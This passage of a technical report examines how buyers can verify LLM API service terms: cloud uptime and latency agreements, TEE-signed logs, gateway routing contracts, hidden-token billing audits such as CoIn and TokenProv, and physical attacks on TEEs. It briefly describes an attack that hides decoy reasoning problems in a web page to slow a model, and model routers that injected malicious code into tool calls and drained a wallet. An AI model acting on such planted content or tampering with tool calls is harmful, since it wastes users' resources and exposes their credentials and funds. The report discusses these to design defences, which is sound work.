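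|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 99.5% | Periods of five minutes or more in which over 5% of requests fail | 10 to 50% |
| Microsoft | 99.9% | The share of requests that fail, averaged over every minute | 10 or 25% |
| AWS | 99.9% | The share of requests that fail, averaged over every five minutes | 10 to 100% |

Over 30 days, a 99.9% uptime target allows about 43 minutes of complete failure, and a 99.5% target allows 3.6 hours. How a provider counts failures can matter more than the target. If 4% of a customer's requests failed throughout the month, Microsoft or AWS would owe a 25% credit. Google would owe nothing, because its formula counts downtime only when the error rate exceeds 5% and would therefore give an uptime of 100%.

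A customer can also lose a credit by switching providers during an outage, because Microsoft and AWS count any interval in which the customer sent no requests as free of errors. If a service fails completely for ten hours, a customer that keeps sending requests records an uptime of 98.6% and qualifies for a 25% credit, while one whose software switches to another provider after five minutes records 99.99% and gets no credit.

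Refusals for lack of capacity usually don't count against uptime either, because uptime formulas mostly count HTTP status codes that begin with 5, which signal a server fault. When a customer's reserved capacity is full, Microsoft returns the code 429, which it documents as part of the design rather than an error.

Google, AWS and Microsoft all require the customer to claim the credit. Google and AWS require the customer's own logs, but Google defines downtime by the error rate on its own servers, and AWS pays only if it confirms the customer's figure. Microsoft asks for a detailed description and then makes a "good faith determination". The credit is the customer's only remedy. All three exclude failures beyond their reasonable control, and AWS also excludes those caused by underlying software that repeatedly crashes a model.

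None of the three covers the quality of answers, so a garbled answer counts as a success if it arrives without an error code.

Some services make no firm promise about uptime. Anthropic, for example, offers "best-effort availability" for standard requests (*Service tiers*). Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) cites Anthropic's own figure of about 99.05% availability for its API over the 90 days to late April 2026, or roughly 20 hours of disruption. Anthropic (2026) reported 99.46% for the 90 days to August 26, or about 12 hours.

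### Speed promises

Providers rarely promise speed to customers who pay per token. Microsoft has no latency agreement for its standard deployments, and Google's covers only customers who reserve capacity for one of three Gemini 2.5 models.

Google's target speed for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 60 tokens per second. Google calculates the median speed of a customer's requests in each five-minute interval, and that median has to reach the target in 99% of the month's intervals. Nearly half the requests in an interval can therefore be slow without the interval missing the target, and Google can miss the target for about seven hours a month without owing a credit.

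OpenAI sells faster processing at a higher price. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists a 99.9% uptime target for every model. It lists speed targets for GPT-5.6 and earlier models, but not for the newer GPT-6 models. OpenAI gives credits for missed speed targets only under eligible enterprise agreements, according to its *Fast mode FAQ*.

Providers can set different speed targets for the same model. For GPT-5.5 on reserved capacity, OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* has a target of 50 tokens per second, while Microsoft has one of 100. Microsoft's documents also give three different ways to measure performance against the target. Its agreement uses the average speed in each minute, a footnote in its planning guide uses the median over five minutes, and the guide's appendix requires 99% of individual requests to beat the target.

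These definitions can give opposite results. Suppose the target is 50 tokens per second and, throughout a five-minute interval, 60% of requests run at 60 tokens per second and 40% at 10. The provider passes if the target applies to the median, which is 60, but fails if it applies to the average, which is 40, or to individual requests.

Google's and Microsoft's latency targets exclude the wait for the first token. Google starts timing at the first visible token, after any hidden reasoning, and Microsoft counts only the tokens after the first. A model could therefore reason for a minute before answering and still meet either target.

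For short answers, the wait for the first token can matter more than the generation speed after it. Artificial Analysis, which independently tests hosted models, compared two services running GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Microsoft's Azure generated 91.0 tokens per second and OpenAI 82.8, but the first token took 1.94 seconds on Azure and 1.14 on OpenAI. With those figures, Azure would finish first only on answers longer than about 735 tokens.

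### Terms that a measured program can support

Whether attestation can support a service-level term depends on where the relevant facts arise.

| Kind of term | Examples | Evidence from the TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Longest accepted input, number format, most requests processed at once | Measured code and a signed record of its settings |
| Event inside the TEE | Processing time, tokens per second, errors in the serving program | Signed log |
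| Event outside the TEE | Time to reach the program, delivery to the buyer, hours when the machine was off | None directly |

A limit on the number of requests processed at once is a useful setting to certify. Serving programs batch requests to use the GPU efficiently, but each customer's answer usually comes more slowly as the batch grows. A provider could promise batches of at most 32, and a buyer could confirm the limit in the measured configuration. Requests could still wait in a queue before they reach the machine.

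Tokens per second is easier for a TEE to certify than uptime, because the program can record when it generates the first and last tokens. Customers often have to rely on the provider's figure. In the forum thread *OpenAI "Priority" Tier SLA*, a customer complained that neither the API's responses nor the usage dashboard showed whether OpenAI was meeting its latency target. An OpenAI employee replied that the company was building a dashboard for eligible customers. Another user suggested that customers log their own requests, but said they would struggle to reproduce OpenAI's calculation without knowing whether its five-minute periods were fixed or sliding. A signed log would let both sides calculate from the same data, once the contract specified the formula.

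The log should include the number of tokens as well as the time. Zhou and colleagues cite an attack in which someone hides decoy reasoning problems in a web page that the model reads. The answer stays the same, but a reasoning model can take up to 46 times as long to produce it. If the log shows 4,000 hidden tokens in 20 seconds, the machine was generating 200 tokens per second and the delay came from the amount of reasoning, whereas 50 tokens in the same time would mean the machine was slow.

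### A clock that the host can't change

An ordinary virtual machine relies on the hypervisor for the time, so a dishonest host could slow the clock to make a 900-millisecond delay look like 200 milliseconds. Intel TDX lets a confidential virtual machine read a processor counter that ticks at a constant rate and can't be altered by the hypervisor. AMD SEV-SNP offers a similar feature called Secure TSC.

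The counter can measure the time between two events in the TEE, including any period when the host paused the virtual machine. If the host stops the machine for half a second after a request arrives, the signed processing time will include that half-second, so the host can't hide the delay. The program can't determine why the time passed.

A counter doesn't know the date, which the program needs in order to assign events to a billing month or a five-minute interval. The program can ask an outside time server, sending a nonce with its request. Suppose the server replies with a signed time T, and the counter shows that the exchange took r seconds. The server signed T at some moment during the exchange, so when the reply arrives

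T ≤ true time ≤ T + r

If the host delays the reply by two seconds, r rises by two seconds, and the program can reject the result as too imprecise. The host can therefore prevent the program from learning the time, but can't secretly give it a wrong time if the time server is honest.

### Missing and erased records

Accurate times don't help if the provider can delete the slow requests from the log. The program can prevent silent deletion by numbering its records and linking each to the one before:

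record n = Sign(n, arrival time, first-token time, last-token time, token count, hash(request), hash(record n − 1))

A customer who receives records 1,041 and 1,043 can tell that record 1,042 is missing. The program can number each customer's requests separately, so customers can check for gaps without seeing one another's records.

The host could try a rollback instead. It controls the disk, so it could save a copy of the program's state in the morning, let the service fail all afternoon, then restore the copy and restart the machine. The program would resume from the morning's number and reuse the numbers it had given to the failed requests. Encrypting the saved state doesn't prevent this, because the old copy is genuine.

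A monotonic counter, which can only go up, prevents rollback. It is kept somewhere the host can't reset it, such as a separate security chip or a group of TEEs on other machines. The program advances the counter whenever it saves its state, and refuses to resume if the saved number is lower than the counter. Customers who keep their latest records provide a further check, since two different signed records with the same number would reveal a rollback.

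The host can still withhold the newest records, which leaves no visible gap. To limit this, the program can send a signed message to a transparency log every minute with the time and its latest record number. If the messages stop at 14:05, nobody can later use them to prove that the service was running at 14:10. Their absence doesn't show whether the machine or the network failed or the host blocked the messages, and a message that arrives proves only that the program was running, not that customers could reach it.

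Sequence numbers also cover only requests that reach the program. If the host drops a request before it arrives, the program never assigns it a number, so the log has no gap.

### Metering computing resources

Researchers built trusted meters for cloud computing before language models became a common service. *S-FaaS* (2019), by Alder, Asokan and colleagues, dealt with clouds that run short programs called functions and charge for the computing time and memory each one uses. Customers normally have to trust the cloud's measurements. *S-FaaS* ran the functions in Intel SGX enclaves and measured their computing time and memory use from inside.

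SGX programs couldn't rely on the operating system's clock, so *S-FaaS* used a second thread in the enclave that counted while the function ran. This thread stopped counting when the operating system interrupted the function, which it detected through a processor feature that catches conflicting memory accesses. On standard benchmarks, the measurements added less than 6.3% to the functions' latency.

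*AccTEE* (2019), by Goltzsche, Nieke and colleagues, measured work in instructions instead of time. It automatically inserted counters into programs in WebAssembly, a portable code format, to keep a running total of the work done. The customer and the machine's owner could both trust the total because the counting took place in an enclave. The accounting added at most 10% to the running time.

Both systems are designed for billing, so they deliberately exclude delays caused by the host. A function that computes for 200 milliseconds and waits 700 for the processor should cost the same as one that computes for 200 without waiting. But a buyer checking latency needs to count the wait, so the meter for a service-level agreement has to use a clock that keeps running while the program waits.

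### The host's power to delay or switch off

TEEs don't guarantee availability, because the program still depends on the host for electricity, processor time and network access, and designers generally accept this limit. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that runs AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks) in confidential virtual machines. Omega's threat model assumes an attacker who controls the hypervisor, network and scheduler, and who can delay the agents or interfere with their inputs and outputs. Omega keeps a tamper-evident log linking each output to its input and to the rules in force, but the paper states that the system does not defend against denial of service.

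A signature alone can't fill this gap, because a machine that is switched off can't sign a statement that it is off. A missing signature could also mean that the buyer never sent a request, or that the network lost it.

Requests can wait outside the TEE even when the host is honest. Bodea and colleagues found that starting a confidential virtual machine took about 18 seconds. They also simulated 12 hours of traffic with 10,000 agents and a million prompts, giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine. The median scheduling delay was 1.8 seconds, but one request in a hundred waited at least 38 seconds, 22.5 times as long as in a design based on containers. A log that starts when the program receives the request would not include this delay.

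Faults in other parts of the service can have the same effect. On May 29, 2026, customers of Azure's OpenAI service had errors and delays for almost seven and a half hours. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) attributes the incident to a load-balancing service that ran short of memory. If the model had been running in a TEE behind that load balancer, its log could have shown normal processing times and no errors all day. By Microsoft's formula, a customer that lost 20% of its requests throughout the incident would have had about 99.8% uptime over 30 days, low enough to claim a 10% credit. The customer would have needed evidence from outside the TEE to support that claim.

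Few studies of hosted models address service-level terms. Of the studies that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, only 13.3% concerned service integrity, availability and cost, or accountability. Even their availability goal mainly covers users or web pages that overload a service with hostile inputs, rather than a provider that fails to deliver the speed it sold.

### A 900-millisecond wait

Suppose an agreement promises the first token within 500 milliseconds. The TEE's signed log shows 200 milliseconds, but the buyer's software measures 900 milliseconds because the host held the request before passing it to the TEE.

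| Event | Time since the buyer sent the request |
|---|---|
| The request reaches the provider's front server | 40 ms |
| The host passes it to the TEE | 660 ms |
| The TEE produces the first token | 860 ms |
| The token reaches the buyer | 900 ms |

The buyer can measure the 900 milliseconds without a synchronised clock, because both events happen on its own machine. Subtracting the 200 milliseconds spent in the TEE leaves 700 spent outside it. This convinces the buyer that the model wasn't the cause, but it doesn't prove a breach to anyone else. The provider can argue that the buyer's connection was slow or that the buyer invented the figure to get a credit.

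Synchronised clocks would help locate the delay. If the buyer's clock and the TEE's agree to within 50 milliseconds, the signed arrival time shows that the request took between 610 and 710 milliseconds to reach the TEE. This still relies on the buyer to report the sending time truthfully. Including a signed timestamp from a public time service in the request would not prove the sending time, because the buyer could obtain the timestamp and then wait 600 milliseconds before sending.

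The buyer gets stronger evidence if the front server signs the request's hash and the time as soon as the request arrives. The buyer might then have one signed record from the front server at 40 milliseconds and another from the TEE at 660. If the two machines' clocks agree, the provider's own signatures show that the request spent 620 milliseconds between the front server and the TEE, and nobody has to trust the buyer's clock.

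However, the front server is outside the TEE, so the provider controls when it signs. The provider could hold the request, sign at 650 milliseconds and blame the internet for the delay. It could also send no acknowledgement and claim that the request never arrived. Moving the acknowledgement into the TEE wouldn't help, because the host can hold the request before the TEE sees it. The host can also hold the answer on its way out. The TEE's log would then show that the token was ready on time, and only the buyer would know when it arrived.

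Independent probes can help separate the provider's delays from the buyer's. A testing company could send requests from several cities and networks. If every probe measures a delay of about 900 milliseconds while the TEE logs 200, the cause is probably something the probes share, such as the provider's front server. If the probes measure only 280 milliseconds, the buyer's longer delay may come from its own connection, or the provider may be delaying that buyer's requests specifically. A probe in the same data centre as the TEE would exclude most internet delay from the measurement.

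Probes need to be frequent. At one a minute, a service with 99.9% uptime would fail about 43 probes in 30 days and one with 99.5% would fail about 216, so the two are easy to tell apart. With hourly probes, the expected numbers would be less than one and about four, and a single failed probe could change the result.

Probes also need to resemble ordinary traffic. Encryption can hide a request's text from the host but not its source address, so the host could forward known probes immediately and delay everyone else's requests. Repeating one prompt can also give misleadingly fast results, because a service that has cached a prompt can return the first token sooner than it would for a customer's new request. Zhou and colleagues cite an audit in the second half of 2024 that found prompt caching at 8 of 17 providers.

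Even good probes may not show which company held a request. If the seller rents its machines from a cloud operator, either company could have done it, since both are outside the TEE. The buyer doesn't need to know which one did if the seller has accepted responsibility for the whole route. But if the terms exclude faults outside the provider's control, the buyer may get no credit until someone establishes which company was responsible.

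A contract could avoid much of this argument by setting two limits. For example, the TEE might have to produce the first token within 300 milliseconds of receiving a request, and the token might have to reach independent probes in named cities within 600 milliseconds of their sending the request. Signed records would show whether the provider met the first limit. If the probes waited 900 milliseconds, the provider would miss the second limit and owe a credit, no matter who had delayed the requests.

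## Resold access: proving the route and the bill

A buyer who goes through a gateway must trust both the gateway and the model provider. The gateway chooses the provider for each request and may switch to another provider or model if the first attempt fails. It can also change the prompt or the response, and it issues the bill. Even if an honest provider runs the right model in a TEE, that doesn't help the buyer if the gateway sends the request elsewhere.

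OpenRouter, one of the largest gateways, reports more than 300 trillion tokens a month, over 10 million users and more than 500 models (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *VERIROUTER*). Developers like gateways because they can reach many models through one connection, and because a gateway can send easy requests to cheap models.

The buyer's encrypted connection usually ends at the gateway, so the operator can read everything that passes through. Zhou and colleagues treat gateways, like providers, as potential attackers, since both can read prompts, substitute models and misreport usage. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, cite a study of 428 model routers that found some inserting malicious code into tool calls and accessing credentials the researchers had planted. One router moved funds out of a researcher's wallet. Outside audits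 can catch some gateways that substitute models or overcharge, but an honest operator also needs a way to prove what its gateway did.

### A contract for each request

Wang and Tian split the gateway in two. The ordinary part handles accounts, quotas and storage, and passes along encrypted messages that it can't read. A smaller program, which they call the attested mediation runtime, runs in a TEE. Only this program decrypts the request, chooses the provider, contacts it over a separate encrypted connection and calculates the charge. The buyer's software checks the program's attestation and opens an attested channel to it.

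A gateway's list of providers and prices changes too often to build into a measured program. Attestation therefore covers only the program that applies the rules, and the rules arrive afterwards as data. With each request, the buyer supplies a contract:

C = (R₀, R, F, k, h)

- R lists the permitted routes. Each route names a provider, a model, an account with that provider and a web address.
- R₀ lists the routes that the gateway may try first.
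- F lists the permitted fallbacks, each with the kinds of failure that allow it.
- k is the largest number of attempts.
- h is the hash of the price list.

The operator signs a policy in the same form, and the runtime allows only what both policies permit, so the operator can narrow the buyer's permissions but can't widen them. Suppose the buyer permits route A first, then B after a timeout, with up to three attempts. The operator permits A, B and C, allows a switch from A to B after a timeout or a rate-limit error, and allows up to two attempts. The runtime will start with A, switch to B only after a timeout, and stop after two attempts. It refuses the request if the two price lists differ or if the policies have no starting route in common.

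Wang and Tian illustrate the rules with a buyer who requires A first and accepts B only after a failure that might be temporary, such as a timeout.

| What happened | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeded | Accept | A is a permitted first route |
| A timed out, then B succeeded | Accept | A timeout permits the switch |
| B succeeded, with no attempt at A | Reject | B is not a permitted first route |
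| A failed permanently, then B succeeded | Reject | This failure does not permit the switch |
| A timed out, then B′ succeeded | Reject | B′ has B's provider and model but a different address |

A simple list of approved providers would accept the first four rows. The third row matters most to a buyer when B is cheaper for the gateway, because the gateway could otherwise send every request to B and say that A was down.

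The runtime can switch routes only before any of the answer has reached the buyer, so an answer never mixes text from two models. If a provider fails partway through an answer, the request ends and the buyer gets no proof of completion.

### The signed closing record

When an answer finishes, the runtime signs a closing record. It contains the full sequence of attempts, the token counts reported by the provider, the charge, and hashes of the request, the contract, the price list and the answer. The buyer's software then:

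1. checks that the signing key belongs to the attested runtime;
2. recomputes the combined rules and compares the attempts with them;
3. hashes the answer it received and compares the result with the record;
4. recalculates the charge from the token counts and the agreed prices.

In one test, Wang and Tian started with the record of a permitted fallback from A to B and deleted the failed attempt at A, leaving only the successful attempt at B. The buyer's software rejected the record because B wasn't allowed to come first.

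The gateway can still withhold the record, leaving the buyer with text that really came through the runtime but no proof that it is complete. Software that acts on an answer, for example by making a payment, should wait for the record before doing anything it can't undo.

The checks take little time. On a single Apple M4 Pro computer with a simulated provider, the protected gateway's 95th-percentile latency was 0.442 milliseconds higher than an ordinary gateway's with one request at a time. With 32 simultaneous requests, it was 4.2 milliseconds, against 2.7 without protection. Peak throughput fell from 13,500 to 10,650 requests per second. These figures exclude TEE overhead because the program ran as ordinary software.

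Wang and Tian also ran the runtime in AWS Nitro Enclaves and sent 30 live requests to a model listed as gpt-5.5. All 30 finished with a record that the buyer's software accepted. The median request took about 3.3 seconds, so a few milliseconds added at the gateway would be hard to notice. Each live contract had only one route, so they tested fallback only with simulated providers.

### What the route leaves unproved

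The upstream provider is outside the protected area. The runtime can verify that it reached the provider's address and can record which model name it requested, but the provider could answer from a 4-bit copy of that model. The closing record therefore proves the route but not which model answered.

A provider that runs its own attested service could fill this gap. The gateway's runtime would check the provider's attestation before sending the request and add a hash of the attestation to the closing record. Wang and Tian's system doesn't do this, and most providers don't offer attestation.

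The operator also controls the network. It can't make the runtime skip A, but it can delay A's replies until they time out, which triggers the permitted switch to B. The record will correctly show a timeout. The contract limits the operator's gain because the runtime charges B's price when B answers, but the operator may still earn a better margin on B. If A times out on a fifth of requests through one gateway and almost never through another, the buyer has reason to suspect the first gateway's operator.

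### Routing rules that stay secret

Wang and Tian's contract suits a buyer who names the models. Some gateways instead choose a model based on the request's topic, and keep their selection method private because it is what they sell. A buyer who sends a medical question may be paying for a specialist model and getting a cheap general one.

Yao and colleagues address this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. Their system, VeriRouter, covers gateways that keep an index of example requests, each linked to a model. The gateway converts a new request into a list of numbers and searches the index for the most similar examples. The models linked to those examples are eligible to answer. The gateway may also add private text to the request, such as system instructions.

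Before the service opens, the gateway publishes commitments to its index and its collection of added text. A commitment works like a salted hash, fixing the data without disclosing it. An independent auditor inspects the secret data and endorses the commitments. The buyer then receives three pieces of evidence with an answer:

- a proof that the chosen model was eligible under the committed index;
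- a proof that the gateway kept the buyer's messages intact and in order, and added only text from the committed collection;
- a certificate, signed by the provider, that links the request, the model and the answer.

Proving the search takes a lot of computation because the search keeps a priority queue, a list from which the program always removes the best remaining candidate. General-purpose proof software replays every change to the queue. Yao and colleagues found that it is enough to prove three facts about the sequence of insertions and removals: the sequence accounts for each inserted item exactly once, each removed item was the best in the queue at that moment, and the items left at the end are in the right order. Their proof of model choice took 21.9 seconds on average on a machine with 32 virtual processors, while SP1, a general-purpose tool, took almost eight hours. Their proof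 about added text took another 4.2 seconds.

Most of this work can happen while the model is writing. In conversations where a turn normally took 28.7 seconds, VeriRouter added 4.1 seconds if the gateway chose a model afresh each turn, and an average of 0.11 seconds if it kept one model for the whole conversation. Short answers are delayed more because less of the work can be done while the model is writing.

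VeriRouter needs no trusted hardware at the gateway, but the operator can still read the buyer's text, and four seconds is much slower than half a millisecond. The proof shows only that the chosen model was eligible, so a gateway could pick the cheapest eligible model every time. Yao and colleagues also assume that providers are honest and don't collude with the gateway, so a provider that signs a false model name defeats the certificate. The system also doesn't check the bill.

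### A bill with four lines

Suppose a provider charges, per million tokens, $2 for new input, $0.20 for cached input and $12 for output, including hidden reasoning. A buyer sends 12,000 tokens, most of them a long document that the service processed an hour ago, and gets back a 400-token answer.

| Line | Tokens | Price per million | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 3,000 | $2.00 | 0.60 cents |
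| Cached input | 9,000 | $0.20 | 0.18 cents |
| Hidden reasoning | 2,600 | $12.00 | 3.12 cents |
| Visible answer | 400 | $12.00 | 0.48 cents |
| Total | 15,000 | | 4.38 cents |

The amount of reasoning is realistic. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) shows an example call that used 2,624 reasoning tokens.

The buyer has to rely on the service's counts of cached and reasoning tokens. If the provider bills all the input as fresh, the total rises to 6.00 cents. If it invents 1,300 extra reasoning tokens, the total is 5.94 cents. Either lie adds more than a third to the bill and leaves the visible answer unchanged.

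Wang and Tian's runtime calculates the charge from the provider's own counts, so it would sign a charge of 4.38 cents if the provider is honest. A gateway can't alter these counts or apply a different price list without invalidating the record. But if a dishonest provider reports 3,900 reasoning tokens, the runtime will sign a charge of 5.94 cents, and all of the buyer's software checks will still pass.

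### Counting reasoning that nobody can read

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to audit hidden reasoning without publishing it. Providers hide this text partly because competitors could train their own models on it.

The provider splits the reasoning into blocks of, say, 512 tokens. It runs the blocks and the individual tokens through an embedding model chosen by the auditor. The model turns text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Each token's fingerprint combines its own embedding with that of its block. The provider hashes the fingerprints into a Merkle tree and gives the auditor the root. When a buyer questions the bill, the auditor asks for the fingerprints at randomly chosen positions, along with the hashes needed to recompute the root. A provider that billed for 3,900 tokens but put only 2,600 in the tree can't supply fingerprints and matching hashes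 for the other 1,300.

A provider could fill the extra positions with junk, so CoIn also tests whether the text makes sense. One small neural network scores how well the sampled tokens fit their block, and another scores how well the block fits the final answer. If a block fails, the audit tries others, and it flags the provider if none leads to a pass.

The method works best against large frauds. When a provider added three fake tokens for every real one, it detected 94.7% of padded responses on average in its best configuration. On the bill above, that much padding would add 7,800 fake tokens and raise the charge from 4.38 cents to 13.74 cents. When a provider forged 10% of the tokens, detection fell to 40.1%. Adding 260 tokens to the 2,600 would raise the bill by about 7%, and the provider would pass most audits.

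Genuine reasoning also strays from the point, and the network that compares blocks with answers wrongly rejected about 12% of genuine blocks. When Sun and colleagues gave a language model the full text of samples that this network had misjudged, the model also rejected 36.7% of the genuine blocks among them. An honest provider that fails an audit has to show the buyer its original reasoning, which the system was meant to avoid.

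Even a perfect relevance test couldn't prove that the advertised model wrote the tokens, because a provider could probably pad the reasoning with on-topic text from a much cheaper model. A token count signed inside a TEE would also keep the text secret, and nobody would have to judge whether the reasoning looks relevant.

### One receipt for each call

A bill can be wrong even when the count for every call is correct. Suppose an AI agent makes two calls through a gateway, costing 4.38 and 1.20 cents. If the gateway submits the receipt for the expensive call twice and leaves out the other, both receipts on the bill have valid signatures and add up to the total, but the buyer pays 8.76 cents instead of 5.58.

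In *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026), Du, Feng and colleagues designed a protocol called TokenProv to catch this. It involves the user, the gateway, the provider and the harness, which is the agent software that decides what calls to make.

1. The user signs an authorization. It names the permitted providers, models and pricing rules, and limits the number of calls, the retries, the tokens and the total spending.
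2. The harness gives each call a new number and passes it to the gateway. Both sign a record of the handoff.
3. The gateway chooses a provider and passes the call on. Again both sign, and this record fixes the price list before the provider does any work.
4. The provider signs one receipt for each call it accepted, with the token counts and the charge.
5. The gateway and the harness sign the final settlement and enter it in an append-only ledger. An auditor can then check it.

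The auditor applies a simple rule to every call number c:

receipts for c = 1 if the provider accepted c, and 0 otherwise

In the example, the expensive call has two receipts and the cheap one has none, so the bill fails. If the gateway conceals the missing call, the provider can still send the auditor its own copy of the signed handoff. A retry gets a new number, so it can't be counted as part of the original call. Calls that fail after acceptance also need receipts, and the user's authorization determines whether they cost anything.

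### Connecting the count to the computation

A signature on a receipt proves only that the provider reported a token count, which could still be false. TokenProv offers two ways to connect the count to what the model did. In one, a measured program in a TEE signs a record that links the call, the model, the token counts and the charge. In the other, the provider commits to its private data about the run when it issues the receipt, and later produces a zero-knowledge proof if an auditor asks for one. Because the provider commits before the auditor chooses which bills to examine, it can't change the data after learning of an audit.

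Cached tokens need more evidence than other tokens, because the discount depends on an earlier request. TokenProv links the state of the cache before each call to a verified state left by a previous call, and counts the tokens that the model reused. A provider that reused 9,000 tokens can't bill them as fresh. The protocol separately counts the tokens that a call writes to the cache, in case the price list includes a charge for them. If the gateway returns a stored answer without running a model, the token count is zero, and the gateway can charge a fee only if the user's authorization allows one.

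The table shows what each system would check on the four-line bill. VeriRouter is missing because it checks none of the lines, although its evidence can help establish which model's prices should apply.

| Line | Attested gateway | CoIn | TokenProv, signed receipts only | TokenProv, with full TEE evidence or proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | Price and arithmetic | Nothing | Price and arithmetic | Count, price and arithmetic |
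| Cached input | Price and arithmetic | Nothing | Price and arithmetic | Count, price and arithmetic |
| Hidden reasoning | Price and arithmetic | Count, and whether the text seems relevant | Price and arithmetic | Count, price and arithmetic |
| Visible answer | Price and arithmetic; the buyer can count | Nothing | Price and arithmetic; the buyer can count | Count, price and arithmetic |
| Repeated or missing calls | The buyer must compare the invoice with its own records | Nothing | Yes, if someone submits the handoffs | Yes, if someone submits the handoffs |

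Du and colleagues built and tested much less than the last TokenProv column describes. They ran their main speed tests with signed receipts and with caching between calls switched off. The proofs they timed cover the arithmetic of the charge, a commitment to the accounting data and a hash of the request. They don't cover the model's computation, so they can't show that the model generated 2,600 reasoning tokens. For the TEE option, they measured only the delay from keeping a signing key in protected hardware on a laptop, which was about 0.23 milliseconds per receipt. The token accounting ran outside the protected area.

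### What TokenProv costs

Du and colleagues ran five models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, with eight model calls per request. Throughput with TokenProv was 94.4 to 107.4% of that without it. Extra work can't make a server faster, so the upper figure reflects variation between runs on shared GPUs. In one round, a model's latency was 42.7% higher with TokenProv, which may also be largely noise.

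The time spent on the protocol itself is a better guide. It was 54 to 66 milliseconds per request while the calls were in progress. For the smallest model, saving the evidence, settling and auditing took another 86 milliseconds afterwards. Requests to that model took about 19 seconds in total.

For a request with eight calls, postponing the limited proofs cut the protocol's part of the user's wait from 1.2 seconds to 8.65 milliseconds. The total work stayed about the same, because the provider still had to generate the proofs for the audit. If auditors examine only a tenth of requests, the protocol uses an average of 124 milliseconds of computation per request.

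### Attacks, and parties who work together

To test the audit, Du and colleagues let an attacker alter bills, repeat or remove receipts, hide accepted calls, mix evidence from different calls and substitute models. The attacker could sign false records as the harness and the gateway, and in some tests as the provider. It had 16 attempts in each of 100 trials and learned after each failure which check had caught it. TokenProv rejected all 1,600 attempts. An ordinary log of signed records accepted the attacker's first attempt in every trial.

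A stronger log, with checks on handoffs and missing receipts, also rejected all 1,600 and took about 12 milliseconds less per request on the smallest model. A gateway operator who wants to stop double billing could therefore get much of the benefit from signed handoffs and one-to-one matching before building proofs of the model's computation.

In all of these tests, the attacker could not reach the user's authorization or the separately kept handoffs. Du and colleagues ran other tests in which the parties holding the evidence colluded.

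| Who colluded | What they did | Record that contradicted them | Result in 500 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway and provider | Mixed evidence from different calls | The harness's signed handoff | Rejected every time |
| Harness and gateway | Hid a call | None | Accepted every time |
| Harness, gateway and provider | Made up a consistent history | None | Accepted every time |

The auditor can only compare records, so it needs at least one from a party that isn't colluding. When the gateway and provider colluded, their false evidence didn't match a handoff record that the harness had kept and that both the harness and the gateway had signed. The audit couldn't determine whether the gateway or the provider was responsible, so it named both. In the other tests, nobody submitted a conflicting record, so the audit found no discrepancy.

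A buyer who runs the harness on its own computers keeps copies of the handoffs, which protect it if the gateway and provider collude. Many buyers instead use a finished agent product whose seller runs both the harness and the gateway. These buyers hold only their authorization, the answer and the bill. An honest provider could still expose a hidden call by submitting the handoff for that call, but it has little reason to check the buyer's bill if the gateway has paid for the call.

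A developer that sells an agent running on its own model, through its own gateway, fills all three roles. Its signed handoffs prove little because the same company signs both sides. A TEE that counts tokens would still stop the developer from charging for calls that never ran, but it wouldn't stop the harness from making real calls that the task didn't need, since TokenProv accepts redundant calls as correctly billed if they stay within the user's authorization. The authorization's spending limit caps how much these calls can cost the buyer.

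## When the seller controls the hardware

Chipmakers developed remote attestation mainly to protect cloud customers from the companies whose machines they rent. A buyer of model access may instead need protection from the model provider. If the provider owns the server, its staff can open the case at any time, and the provider saves money if a false report lets it serve a cheaper model. Signed answers, attested scores and receipts lose their value if the server's owner can learn the keys that sign them.

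### Who can open the server

| Where the model runs | Who has physical access | Who gains from a false report |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own machines | The provider's staff | The provider, which keeps the savings from a cheaper model |
| A large cloud's machines | The cloud company's staff | The provider, but not the cloud company unless it also sells the model |
| An anonymous operator's machines | Someone the buyer can't identify | The operator, which collects fees for work it didn't do |

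A provider that rents hardware from a large cloud company can't easily tamper with it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by someone at the blockchain company Ritual, describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. The provider would need help from the cloud company's employees, who have little to gain from the fraud.

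When a cloud company sells its own model, as Google does with Gemini, the seller and the operator are the same company. Google also designs some of its own AI chips, so it could be the seller, the operator and the hardware maker.

Operators are often anonymous in blockchain networks, some of which let anyone add a machine and earn fees if it presents a valid attestation report. An operator can tamper with the machine in private for as long as necessary, and a cheated buyer may have nobody to sue.

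### What the designs assume

Most proposed systems for certifying models leave physical attacks out of scope. Chantasantitam and colleagues, whose framework produced attested benchmark scores on an H100, assume an attacker who controls the host's software. They trust the Intel and NVIDIA hardware and do not consider attacks that tap the memory connections or swap the GPU.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) addresses machines with untrusted operators. It still assumes that Intel's and NVIDIA's protections work correctly, and it excludes side channels (leaks through timing, power use or patterns in encrypted data) beyond those in the vendors' threat models. Those threat models leave out many of the things a machine's owner can do to it.

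General guides may give buyers a different impression. RAND's guide to confidential computing repeats a claim by Vaultody, a company that stores digital assets, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". Intel has never promised this for its servers. In a 2021 paper, it said that their memory encryption did not cover such attacks.

### Physical attacks since 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on server TEEs, each using a cheap device placed between the processor and its memory.

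| Attack | Hardware affected | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | A key for signing attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel's report-signing keys, and a program's signing keys on AMD |

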